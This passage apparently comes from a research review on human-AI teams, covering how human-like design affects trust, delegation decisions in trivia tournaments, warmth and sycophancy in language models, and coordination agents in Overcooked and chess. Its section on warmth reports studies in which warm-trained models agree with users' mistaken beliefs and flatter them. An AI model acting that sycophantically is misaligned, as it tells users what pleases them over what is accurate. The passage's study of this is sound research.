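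Another 20 people played with a "humanized" AI, which imitated the choices of participants in the first experiment, with the normally confident AI, or with both. They trusted the humanized AI more (a median of 75% against 65%), but teams performed better with the normal one. The likely reason, again, is that the normal AI's confidence was a better guide to whether its choice was good. The researchers calculated that confidence partly from whether the choice was optimal, so teams tended to follow the AI when it was right. The humanized AI's confidence came from ratings that people had given, which were much less informative about the quality of a choice. The two AIs also used different strategies, so the lower scores with the humanized AI do not show that human-likeness itself harmed performance. These results are preliminary and come from small samples.

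Another study tested the effect of displaying an AI's confidence, using a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Sixty-six people directed a robot through a collapsed hotel, unaware that an experimenter was controlling it. Its recommendations for treating survivors were right 70% of the time, and it displayed its confidence in them on only one of two missions. The analysis covered each person's first mission. When the robot did not display its confidence and communicated at least partly in text, people who saw it as more human-like were more likely to follow its recommendations in line with how much they trusted it overall. They may have used a general impression instead of information about each case.

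This result is tentative. Each group had between 9 and 13 people, and the researchers ran 18 tests at a 10% significance threshold, so about two would come out positive by chance, compared with the five that did. The researchers also measured compliance with right and wrong recommendations together, so the results cannot show whether displayed confidence improved calibration.

### Handing over the decision

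In all these experiments, people either saw the AI's answer before deciding or made their own choice alongside it. Reliance is harder to calibrate when people delegate, because they must decide whether to let the AI act without knowing what it will do. In *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, Deng, Li and Zhang (2024) registered a trial in which people play a trust game with a shopping agent that is explainable, human-like, both or neither. They planned for about 300 people in each group, far more than in most experiments on human-likeness.

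This design can show whether explanations and human-like cues affect trust separately, or whether one changes the effect of the other. It is less suited to measuring calibration, because the registered outcomes include stated trust and "objective trust" but not whether people delegate more often to an agent that deserves it. The trial was also registered in July 2024, some months after its listed start in January, so the registration protects less than usual against researchers choosing their outcomes after seeing data.

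*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both delegation and advice in trivia tournaments. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. The systems had opaque nicknames such as Magicarp, and players had to learn from experience which were good.

In one part of each game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one team's AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI immediately.

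The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, usually by a small margin, and too early in 18%, by about 10 questions on average. A bad early impression could therefore deprive a team of useful help for half a game, a loss that trust resilience might prevent.

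In the other part, teams gave their own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided together. Teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for an AI picked at random. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and that AIs misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had been right. Both rates measure how teams took advice, though they could easily be mistaken for rates of bad delegation.

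Both rates are low, but they leave out cases where a team adopts a wrong AI answer after having no answer of its own, or no confidence in one. Teams were in that position about half the time. They then adopted an AI's answer in 96% of cases, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of those. These teams don't count as misled because they had no right answer to give up. The rate of missed opportunities is also uncertain, because the paper reports elsewhere that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time, which would mean they missed 5.6%.

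Teams did much worse when one of the two AIs agreed with their wrong answer. They then failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 60.7% of the time in Gor and colleagues' published version, and 64.5% in an earlier one. When a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to choose between their answers did about as well as chance. The systems came from different developers and used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

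Players nevertheless learned which AI to believe. When the two AIs disagreed on the hardest questions, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. HATEM would predict this for people who see repeated results, and it happened even though the AIs had no face or human voice. Players were less good at judging explanations. They tended to favour explanations that included quotations or resembled the question's wording, but signs that the AI had understood the question were a better guide to whether it was right. Still, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw an explanation that pointed to specific clues in the question.

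## Human-like conversation and trust in chatbots

Many AI teammates run on the same language models as public chatbots, so they have a chatbot's conversational manner. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) notes that people mostly discuss human-sounding AI in connection with inappropriate personal relationships, but that it is increasingly a professional issue too.

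Chatbot studies are often much larger than team experiments, and some use live conversation instead of a picture or a recorded greeting. But most have no shared task, so they can show whether people enjoy, use and trust a human-like system, but not whether it improves a team's results.

### Engagement without more trust

Engagement is how much people use a system, enjoy it and want to return to it. It differs from trust, since a person may enjoy chatting with a system but not trust it to answer questions about their medication. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*.

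In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes. They knew it was a chatbot and discussed everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. Participants also described in their own words what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 23% its speed, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants may therefore have rated it as conscious partly because they were asked about it. The percentages from the descriptions are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into categories and even the human coders often disagreed about them.

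The second study tested whether a more human-like design changes what people do. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of the chatbot, varying two sets of features:

- **Design:** the human-like version had a person's name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style.
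- **Sociability:** the sociable version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale, human-like design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points, sociability alone by 0.18 and both together by 0.39. The combined effect is almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so neither set of features seems to have strengthened the other's effect.

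Participants then played a trust game in which they received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.20 standard deviations or more, which is much stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result alone. Stated trust did not rise significantly overall either.

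One likely reason is that the human-like versions did not seem any more competent or intelligent. If people trust a chatbot because they think it is capable and shares their goals, a friendlier manner gives them little reason to trust it more.

However, the trust game is a poor guide to whether people would accept the chatbot's advice. Participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, which would make people cautious even after a pleasant conversation. They also had to judge whether it would share money, whereas accepting advice depends on judging whether an answer is correct.

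People engaged more with the most human-like version, sending it 0.25 standard deviations more messages than the least human-like one. But the sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions, and people may simply have answered them. In a work team, extra messages could help if they clear up a misunderstanding, or waste time if they are small talk, as Ju and Aral would expect.

In the first study, 76% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot. But people can prefer a system that serves them badly, so a company that measures engagement could wrongly conclude that its human-like design is a success. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which participants preferred flattering chatbots to franker ones, even when the flattering ones gave them bad advice.

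In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied chatbots' warmth, competence and empathy across more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people, and found that warmth predicted trust. Participants averaged about 17 conversations each, which gave them more chance to notice differences than people who met a single version for a few minutes.

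The study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tested only one model, from 2024, in text conversations about everyday topics. Its participants had no answers to accept or reject, so it did not measure calibration. People might respond differently to a human-like manner when they need medical advice, or after months of working with the same assistant.

### Differences between countries

In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues identified these two groups after seeing the results, which exaggerates how neatly countries divide. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. People in countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to give higher ratings,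 but with only ten countries the correlation was not significant.

The second study found some effects on trust and engagement within countries. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more engaged, more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and people said they trusted it more. In Japan, the version with human-like design but low sociability made people less willing to use the chatbot again and less likely to see it as a friend, and they said they trusted it less.

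Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may have experienced an uncanny valley, perhaps because familiarity with human-like machines had raised their expectations. But these participants did not find even the most human-like version significantly more human. They may instead have disliked something specific, such as the emojis, informal tone or uneven speed.

These comparisons are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.40 standard deviations or more. The researchers compared three human-like versions with the machine-like one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these 108 comparisons would be significant by chance. The researchers had written an analysis plan but, because of an upload problem, had not formally registered it before collecting data.

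The most human-like version significantly raised ratings of human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The paper's abstract therefore overstates how consistent the effect was when it describes an increase in anthropomorphism across all the sampled countries. A company should test a design in each country where it plans to use it, but these results are too uncertain to justify giving Brazilian teams a chatty assistant and Japanese teams a plain one.

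### Voice, "I" and age

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 1,485 American adults from a larger experiment that the same team had reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024). Participants submitted 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Half only read the answers, and the others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

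The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by about half a point on a scale with a maximum of 25. It also made the same answers seem more accurate. The odds of a higher accuracy rating were about 1.25 times as high with the voice, if the regression uses the standard coding. The voice had no direct effect on whether participants said they would check an answer elsewhere, but that analysis held rated accuracy constant. Participants were less inclined to check answers they thought accurate, so a voice could still reduce checking by making answers seem more accurate.

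Saying "I" instead of "the system" made no detectable difference. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person wording was part of an expression of doubt, whereas in this study it was in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times and could ignore.

Age mattered more than either cue. People aged 18 to 26 rated the system less human, less trustworthy and less accurate than the average participant did. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, rated it more human than average but its answers less accurate. Seeing a system as human therefore does not always go with believing what it says. The voice's effect on perceived human-likeness and accuracy was similar across generations.

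Older people were also more likely to say they would check answers about health and medication, and less likely to say they would check those about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that medical answers matter more to people over 60 because they are more likely to have an illness or take several medicines. If so, people may decide how much to check based on how serious a mistake would be, as well as on how human the system seems.

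Other studies disagree about how anthropomorphism changes with age. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that it rose with age and then fell, peaking at about 48 if their equation uses age in years. *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) found more anthropomorphism among adults than among teenagers in online communities devoted to AI companions. A survey at one point in time also cannot separate the effect of being young from that of growing up with particular technology, so today's young adults may or may not stay sceptical as they age.

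An earlier abstract of the study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, reports 1,530 participants and describes the subject as trust calibration. But the experiment could not show how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, because every answer was accurate. Young people's scepticism was a disadvantage with these answers, but it could have protected them from a less accurate system.

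### Seeming human and being trusted

People who see an AI as more human often trust it more, but this does not mean that a human-like design will increase trust. In the experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. Participants who saw the adviser as more human tended to trust it more, with correlations of .39 for cognitive trust and .59 for affective trust. However, neither kind of trust differed significantly between the eight designs, which varied only slightly in how human the adviser seemed.

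Correlations like these can arise even if the design has no effect on trust. Someone who likes chatbots may give high ratings on every question, and already trusting the adviser may make someone see it as more human. Participants also answered all the questions just after their conversation with the chatbot, so enjoying it could have raised every score. As with perceived mind in the "teammate" experiments, researchers cannot randomly assign how human a person finds a chatbot, so they need to compare trust between the designs themselves.

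That comparison found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small one. Suppose the whole association between perceived human-likeness and affective trust were causal. Affective trust rose by 0.40 points for each extra point of perceived human-likeness, and the fully human-like adviser scored 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the fully machine-like one. We would then expect the human-like adviser to gain

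0.57 × 0.40 ≈ 0.23 points

of affective trust on a seven-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations. With about 157 people per design, a comparison of two designs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.32 standard deviations. The experiment therefore does not prove that the design had no effect, but any effect was probably much smaller than the correlations suggest.

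The association was also weaker among people who said they knew more about finance. People who know more may be less influenced by how human an adviser seems, or they may have other ways to judge the adviser. The researchers measured knowledge only through self-ratings, so confidence may explain part of the difference.

### Warmth and accuracy

Most of the experiments on appearance and voice kept the AI's accuracy the same and changed only its manner. Changing a language model's manner may also change its answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

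The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned existing models, training them further on the rewritten conversations. On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests.

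The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about the same as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except for Llama-8b, which got worse on general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warmth probably caused the errors.

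Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made a different comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on conversations from the same source, using either warm rewrites of the replies or the originals. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on three tests that both teams used. The results from Shi and colleagues are averaged across their models.

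| Test | Ibrahim and colleagues, warm replies | Shi and colleagues, warm replies | Shi and colleagues, original replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on the original replies hurt test results about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues argue that this was mainly because the models were trained on long conversations but tested on short factual questions.

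This weakens the case against warmth but does not overturn it. Shi and colleagues trained smaller models than the earlier study did, on almost ten times as many conversations, which may have done more general damage. One model's score on a mathematics test fell 27 points after training on the original replies, whereas the earlier study's warm models kept their mathematics scores. The sycophancy test also left little room for warmth to increase sycophancy, since one model's answers went against the user's view only about 4% of the time even before fine-tuning.

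Their experiments with prompts avoid the problem of training data. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised a Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it reason. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without retraining, but the effect depends on the model and the task. GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when prompted to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

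Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that matched the tests more closely. Warm training then reduced factual accuracy only slightly, but all three models became less honest, as measured by whether their answers under pressure stayed consistent with their stated beliefs. Models that learned to vary their tone with the subject scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones.

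*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 models, also found that the effect varies between them. Agreeable personas made some models much more sycophantic but had little effect on others, so a company that gives a work assistant a personality prompt cannot assume that the prompt changes only the tone.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then withheld validation that the user deserved more often than before.

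A less accurate AI hurts a team less when the person is better at spotting its mistakes. In the earlier example with three users, suppose a warmer manner lowers the AI's accuracy from 70% to 63% and people accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. User A, who accepts everything, loses the full 7 points, while User C, who is good at telling right advice from wrong, loses about 3.

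Sycophancy could do more harm than this, because it makes the AI wrong in the same cases as the person. An AI teammate is most useful when it is right and the person would have been wrong, but a sycophantic one may agree with the person if it is given their view first. The person then has no conflicting advice to accept or reject. A study that counts only initial disagreements, as Berger and colleagues do, would leave these cases out, so the person's calibration could look good even though the team lost much of the AI's benefit.

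## Building agents that act as people do

An AI can also be human-like in how it does a task, whatever its face, voice or manner. Researchers mostly study this with cooperative games, where the team's score measures how well the players work together.

Building an agent that acts like a person is a different goal from building one that works well with people. The second kind of agent has to cope with what people do, but it doesn't have to do the same things itself.

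### Four ways to train a partner

The usual way to train a game-playing agent is self-play. A program controls both players, starting with random moves, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to points more likely. After enough games, the agent plays very well with a copy of itself.

In a competitive game, it matters little that a self-play agent has never met a person, because an opponent's mistakes can only help it. But in a cooperative game, a plan that needs a perfect partner can fail badly. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give an example of a choice that earns 8 points if the partner responds in the best way and 1 point otherwise. Suppose that a safer choice always earns 4 points. The risky choice is then better on average only if

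8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 4

where *p* is the probability that the partner responds well. This means *p* must be above about 43%. A self-play agent acts as if *p* were close to 100%.

Self-play can also lead agents to develop private codes. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints about their cards, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Carroll and colleagues point out that no human would immediately understand this code.

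An imitation agent learns from people through a method called behaviour cloning. Researchers record people playing together and train a neural network to predict each player's next action from the situation. The agent then plays by taking the actions the network predicts.

A human-model agent trains with an imitation agent as its partner. It learns by trial and error which actions raise the team's score with that partner. It gets no reward for acting like a person itself.

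A varied-partner agent also learns by trial and error, but it practises with many artificial partners that differ in skill and habits. This requires no recordings of people. Researchers hope that an agent that can work with all these partners can also work with a human stranger.

### Practising with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues compared several of these agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens:

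- In Cramped Room, the chefs easily get in each other's way.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef is better placed for different jobs.
- In Coordination Ring, the chefs have to move around a ring without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither chef can make and deliver a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, the best strategy is to pass onions across a counter, which is not obvious.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half to build a human model for training and the other half to build a separate stand-in for a person for testing. The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves. With the stand-in, the agent trained with the human model did best, the imitation agent tended to come second, and the self-play agents struggled to match it.

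They then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent: a self-play agent, an agent from a small population that had trained together, or a human-model agent. The human-model agent scored significantly higher overall. It beat both other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. In some cases it did better with a person than two people did together.

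The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, perhaps because real people adapted to the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent kept to one route to deliver soup even when a person was in the way. Unlike the simulated partners, people could learn to move aside.

The human-model agent did less well when its model of people was poor. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation agents scored much lower than people did, so the human-model agent had learned to work with a partner unlike the people it would meet. Carroll and colleagues think this explains its weaker results there. In Asymmetric Advantages, the problem was instead that the trial-and-error training worked badly from one of the two starting positions, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

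A wrong model harmed an agent that planned its moves from explicit predictions even more. The planner did well with an exact copy of the stand-in's decision rules, but with the model from the other half of the recordings, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Both models came from people playing the same game in the same kitchens, so even a fairly similar model can mislead an agent that relies on it too heavily.

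### Practising without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. Imitation agents behave less predictably than self-play agents, so training with one exposes an agent to a wider range of situations, which might help even if the partner does not resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents had not solved the problem.

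But their population had only three agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried a much more varied one. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately from different random starting points, so that they can develop different habits. Save three copies of each agent: one before training, one when it is about half as good as it will become, and one when it is fully trained.
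2. Stop these 96 copies from learning any further. Train a new agent by pairing it with randomly chosen copies.

Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adjust to them. It trains with beginners as well as experts, and with partners that have learned different ways of doing the same job.

Strouse and colleagues compared this varied-partner agent with a self-play agent, a population of 32 agents that trained together, and their own version of the human-model agent. Each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and earned 10 cents per soup. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred.

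The varied-partner agent scored significantly higher overall than every other type, and at least as high in each kitchen. Participants also preferred it to every other type, though the preference over the human-model agent was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination kitchens, they sometimes preferred other agents.

Participants clearly preferred the agent trained with a model of people to the agents that had trained together, although both kinds delivered similar numbers of soups with human partners. Training with a model of people may therefore make an agent more pleasant to work with even when it does not raise the score.

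The agent needed to practise with partners of different skill levels. When Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained copies from its training partners, its average with a stand-in for a person fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7. It also did significantly worse with real people. Increasing the number of original self-play agents from 32 to 128 made little difference.

Human data may still be useful despite these results. Strouse and colleagues compared practising with many varied partners to practising with a single imitation agent, which was a rough model of a person. They also recorded about a third less play per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues had. Their paper suggests combining the two methods and cites a simulation study in which practising with several imitation agents made an agent more robust.

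### Newer agents and real people

Researchers often test new agents only with artificial stand-ins for people, such as imitation agents. These tests cannot show how well people will adapt to the new agents. Two more recent Overcooked papers also tested their agents with real people.

In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) studied how well an agent works with new partners in new kitchens. The agent practised with earlier versions of itself in 6,000 automatically generated kitchens, and its training concentrated on combinations of kitchen and partner that had produced low scores. The researchers then tested it with 20 people in five new kitchens. It scored higher than three rival agents in all but the hardest. Participants also ranked it as more collaborative and preferred it overall, although their preferences were mixed in the hardest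 kitchen.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, trained an agent with 16 artificial partners that differed in habits and skill. One part of the agent tracks the game and chooses among up to six patterns of behaviour, and another part carries out the chosen pattern. The training rewards the agent for keeping these patterns distinct, so that it can respond differently to different partners. The researchers compared the agent with HiPT, an earlier agent that also switches between patterns, by having 24 people play with both.

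| Kitchen | Score with HiPT | Score with the new agent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 58% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

The paper reports improvements of 22% to 47%, but the improvements calculated from its scores are 30% to 75%. It gives no measure of how much the scores varied between people, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not complete both sessions. To keep the sessions short, Ahmad and colleagues also left a stronger rival than HiPT out of the test with people. That rival, Fictitious Co-Play with an imitation agent, had beaten HiPT in all five kitchens in their earlier tests.

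Neither paper tested people with an agent trained with a model of human play. They show that varied-partner training has improved, but not whether training with a good human model would now work better.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people played with different types of bot without knowing which type they had. They rated each bot's play and teamwork, and pressed a button whenever its last move seemed questionable. Hiding the type prevents a label from affecting the ratings, and the button records judgements of individual moves, which a questionnaire at the end would miss.

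### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

Researchers can base an agent's human-like behaviour on a theory of how people think, as well as on recordings of people. For example, researchers built a synthetic pilot to work in a three-member drone crew using ACT-R, a computer model of human thought.

Cohen, Demir and colleagues describe a later experiment with this task in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. The navigator tells the pilot about the route and any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot flies the drone and agrees on a suitable speed and altitude with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether it was good. The crew communicates by text, so the pilot has to exchange the right information with both teammates at the right time.

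In this Wizard of Oz study, 44 participants worked in 22 pairs, each with a navigator and a photographer. They believed that the pilot was synthetic, but a trained experimenter played the part, using a restricted vocabulary like that of the ACT-R pilot. Participants had "cheat sheets" to help them communicate with the pilot, so they were adapting their language to it, although a pilot based on human thought might not be expected to require this.

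Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions. In most missions, a display failed at one target and the pilot behaved abnormally at another, for example by giving wrong information. Crews got better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming the pilot's abnormal behavior. Photographers' trust in the pilot fell between the end of the first session and the end of the second.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that participants were calibrating their view of the pilot, but lower trust is not better calibration if the crew is also getting worse at dealing with the pilot's mistakes. Participants also completed the second trust questionnaire just after a simulated cyberattack in which the pilot gave harmful false information. The attack alone could have lowered their trust.

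The researchers also counted how often participants treated the pilot as a person in their messages, by calling it "he" or saying "please", and how often they treated it as an object, by calling it "it". In results published in 2026 for 44 people doing this task, neither kind of language was related to team performance. Treating the pilot as a person was also unrelated to trust, but people who treated it more as an object tended to find it less trustworthy and less human. Saying "please" may just be a habit that makes communication easier.

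Because all the crews had the same kind of pilot, the experiment can't show whether they would have been more successful with an openly human pilot or with one that behaved less like a person.

### Human-like and stronger partners in chess

Chess programs have long been much stronger than people, but a strong partner can be hard to work with. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engines often recommend lines that most players cannot follow, because each line depends on a precise sequence of further moves. Even an excellent move may hurt the team if the next player doesn't know how to continue.

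Maia, a chess engine trained on human games, gives researchers a human-like alternative to other engines. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia and found that it predicted people's moves much better than existing engines. It can also imitate players at a particular skill level. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia picks the same move as the human player more than half the time, although players have more than 30 legal moves on average. It also shares some human habits, such as a preference for captures and checks.

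*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used Maia in place of a weak human player and looked for its best partner in two chess variants. In one, a coin toss before each move decided which teammate would play it. In the other, hand-and-brain chess, the partner was the "brain", which names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia was the "hand", which chooses a move with that type of piece.

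One of their agents used Maia to predict what the hand would do. For each type of piece, it calculated the team's expected chance of winning:

expected chance = sum of (probability that the hand plays the move × chance of winning after that move)

Suppose the best knight move would give the team a 70% chance of winning, but the hand would find it only 30% of the time and otherwise play a move that gives a 40% chance. Naming the knight then gives the team a 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49% chance of winning. Suppose also that the hand would find a bishop move with a 60% chance of winning 90% of the time, and otherwise play one with a 50% chance. Naming the bishop then gives the team a 59% chance. A conventional engine would name the knight because the best knight move is stronger, while the predictive agent would name the bishop.

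Hamade and colleagues tested three kinds of agent that took Maia's behaviour into account. Each agent partnered Maia against a team of Maia and Leela, a superhuman engine. All three won more than half of the points in both games, counting a draw as half a win. The predictive agent won 66.5% in the coin-toss game. The best agent in hand-and-brain, which searched ahead using Maia's judgement, won 60%. That agent scored less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess.

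When Maia played without a stronger brain, it scored only 40% against the team of Leela and Maia, so being similar to Maia was not enough to match that team. Maia made every choice itself, which ruled out disagreement with a partner but also left its mistakes uncorrected.

Only part of the winning agents' advantage came from helping their partner. The best hand-and-brain agent made its partner play slightly worse. It seems to have won by creating positions in which the weak player on the other team made larger mistakes. This would not help in a task without an opponent, such as checking a document. The predictive agent, however, helped its partner in both games.

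The advantage also depended on having the right model of the partner. Hamade and colleagues tested the predictive agent in the coin-toss game with imitations of 23 individual players, but the agent used a general model of players at a similar level. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly more than half of the points with 18 of the 23 imitations. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened conventional engine of about the same strength, the agents designed for Maia lost, so an agent needs to know what kind of mistakes its partner makes as well as how strong the partner is.

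The experiments above had no human players, but *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) paired 21 chess club members with Maia in hand-and-brain chess and let them choose their role on every turn. The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against computer opponents matched to each person's rating. But on scales from 0 to 6, players rated their trust in Maia at 3 and the team's cohesion at 2.4. Winners gave higher ratings, so the scores partly reflect how the game went.

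The researchers chose Maia partly because they expected human-like errors to make its decisions easier to interpret. In interviews, however, several players said they could not work out what it was trying to do. One described its play as "either reasonable or really, really stupid". Another became convinced it was making worse moves on purpose.

Maia may not have seemed human-like to these players. It always played at an intermediate level, while their ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, so strong players could find its mistakes absurd and beginners could find its good moves baffling. It also could not explain its choices. Players knew only that their partner was an AI, and some had expected it to play better than they did.

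Players tried to work out when to rely on Maia. Some took the brain role to protect valuable pieces from its mistakes, and one gave it an obvious decision to test whether it would detect a threatened piece. But moves on turns when players switched roles lost about 29% more value than moves on other turns, perhaps because players switched when they were already unsure.

Nargund and colleagues did not test a stronger engine such as Leela, so we don't know whether it would have won more games or confused people even more. Pairing the same people with Maia and with Leela would answer this. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) recommends that studies of human-AI chess also measure the person and the engine alone, which any test of complementarity requires. Leela alone would probably beat any team that had to let Maia make half of its moves, so a compatible partner is most valuable when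 a person has to take part.

### Resembling people or predicting them

In these experiments, agents that predicted human behaviour did better than agents that imitated it. In the Overcooked simulations, an agent trained to respond to a human model did better than one that acted as the model did. In chess, Maia did worse on its own than with a superhuman brain, and agents that took Maia's likely mistakes into account did better still.

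Strouse and colleagues' agent shows that this does not require an explicit model of people. It has a memory of the game so far and has practised with many partners, so it can respond to its current partner's actions. Such an agent may come to resemble people, but only in ways that help. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. But it moved around more than the other agents in most kitchens, while people spent most of their time standing still. Copying this habit would probably have made it a worse partner.

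The case against imitation agents is weaker when their partners are real people than when they are simulated. Carroll and colleagues never paired people with their imitation agent. They inferred that it would have done worse than the human-model agent, because the human-model agent sometimes outscored pairs of people and an imitation agent rarely outperforms the people it copies. But people also have to predict what their partner will do, so they might coordinate more easily with an agent that has familiar habits, even if it is less skilled. An imitation agent cannot get this benefit with a simulated partner that never adapts. The chess interviews suggest that it does not always get it with people.

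A partner that predicts people well may still not help them judge when it is wrong. Overcooked players don't accept or reject advice, so their scores and preferences don't measure how well calibrated their trust is. An agent that quietly works around a person's mistakes could raise the team's score while giving the person little chance to learn the agent's weaknesses.

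## Field experiments on human-AI teams

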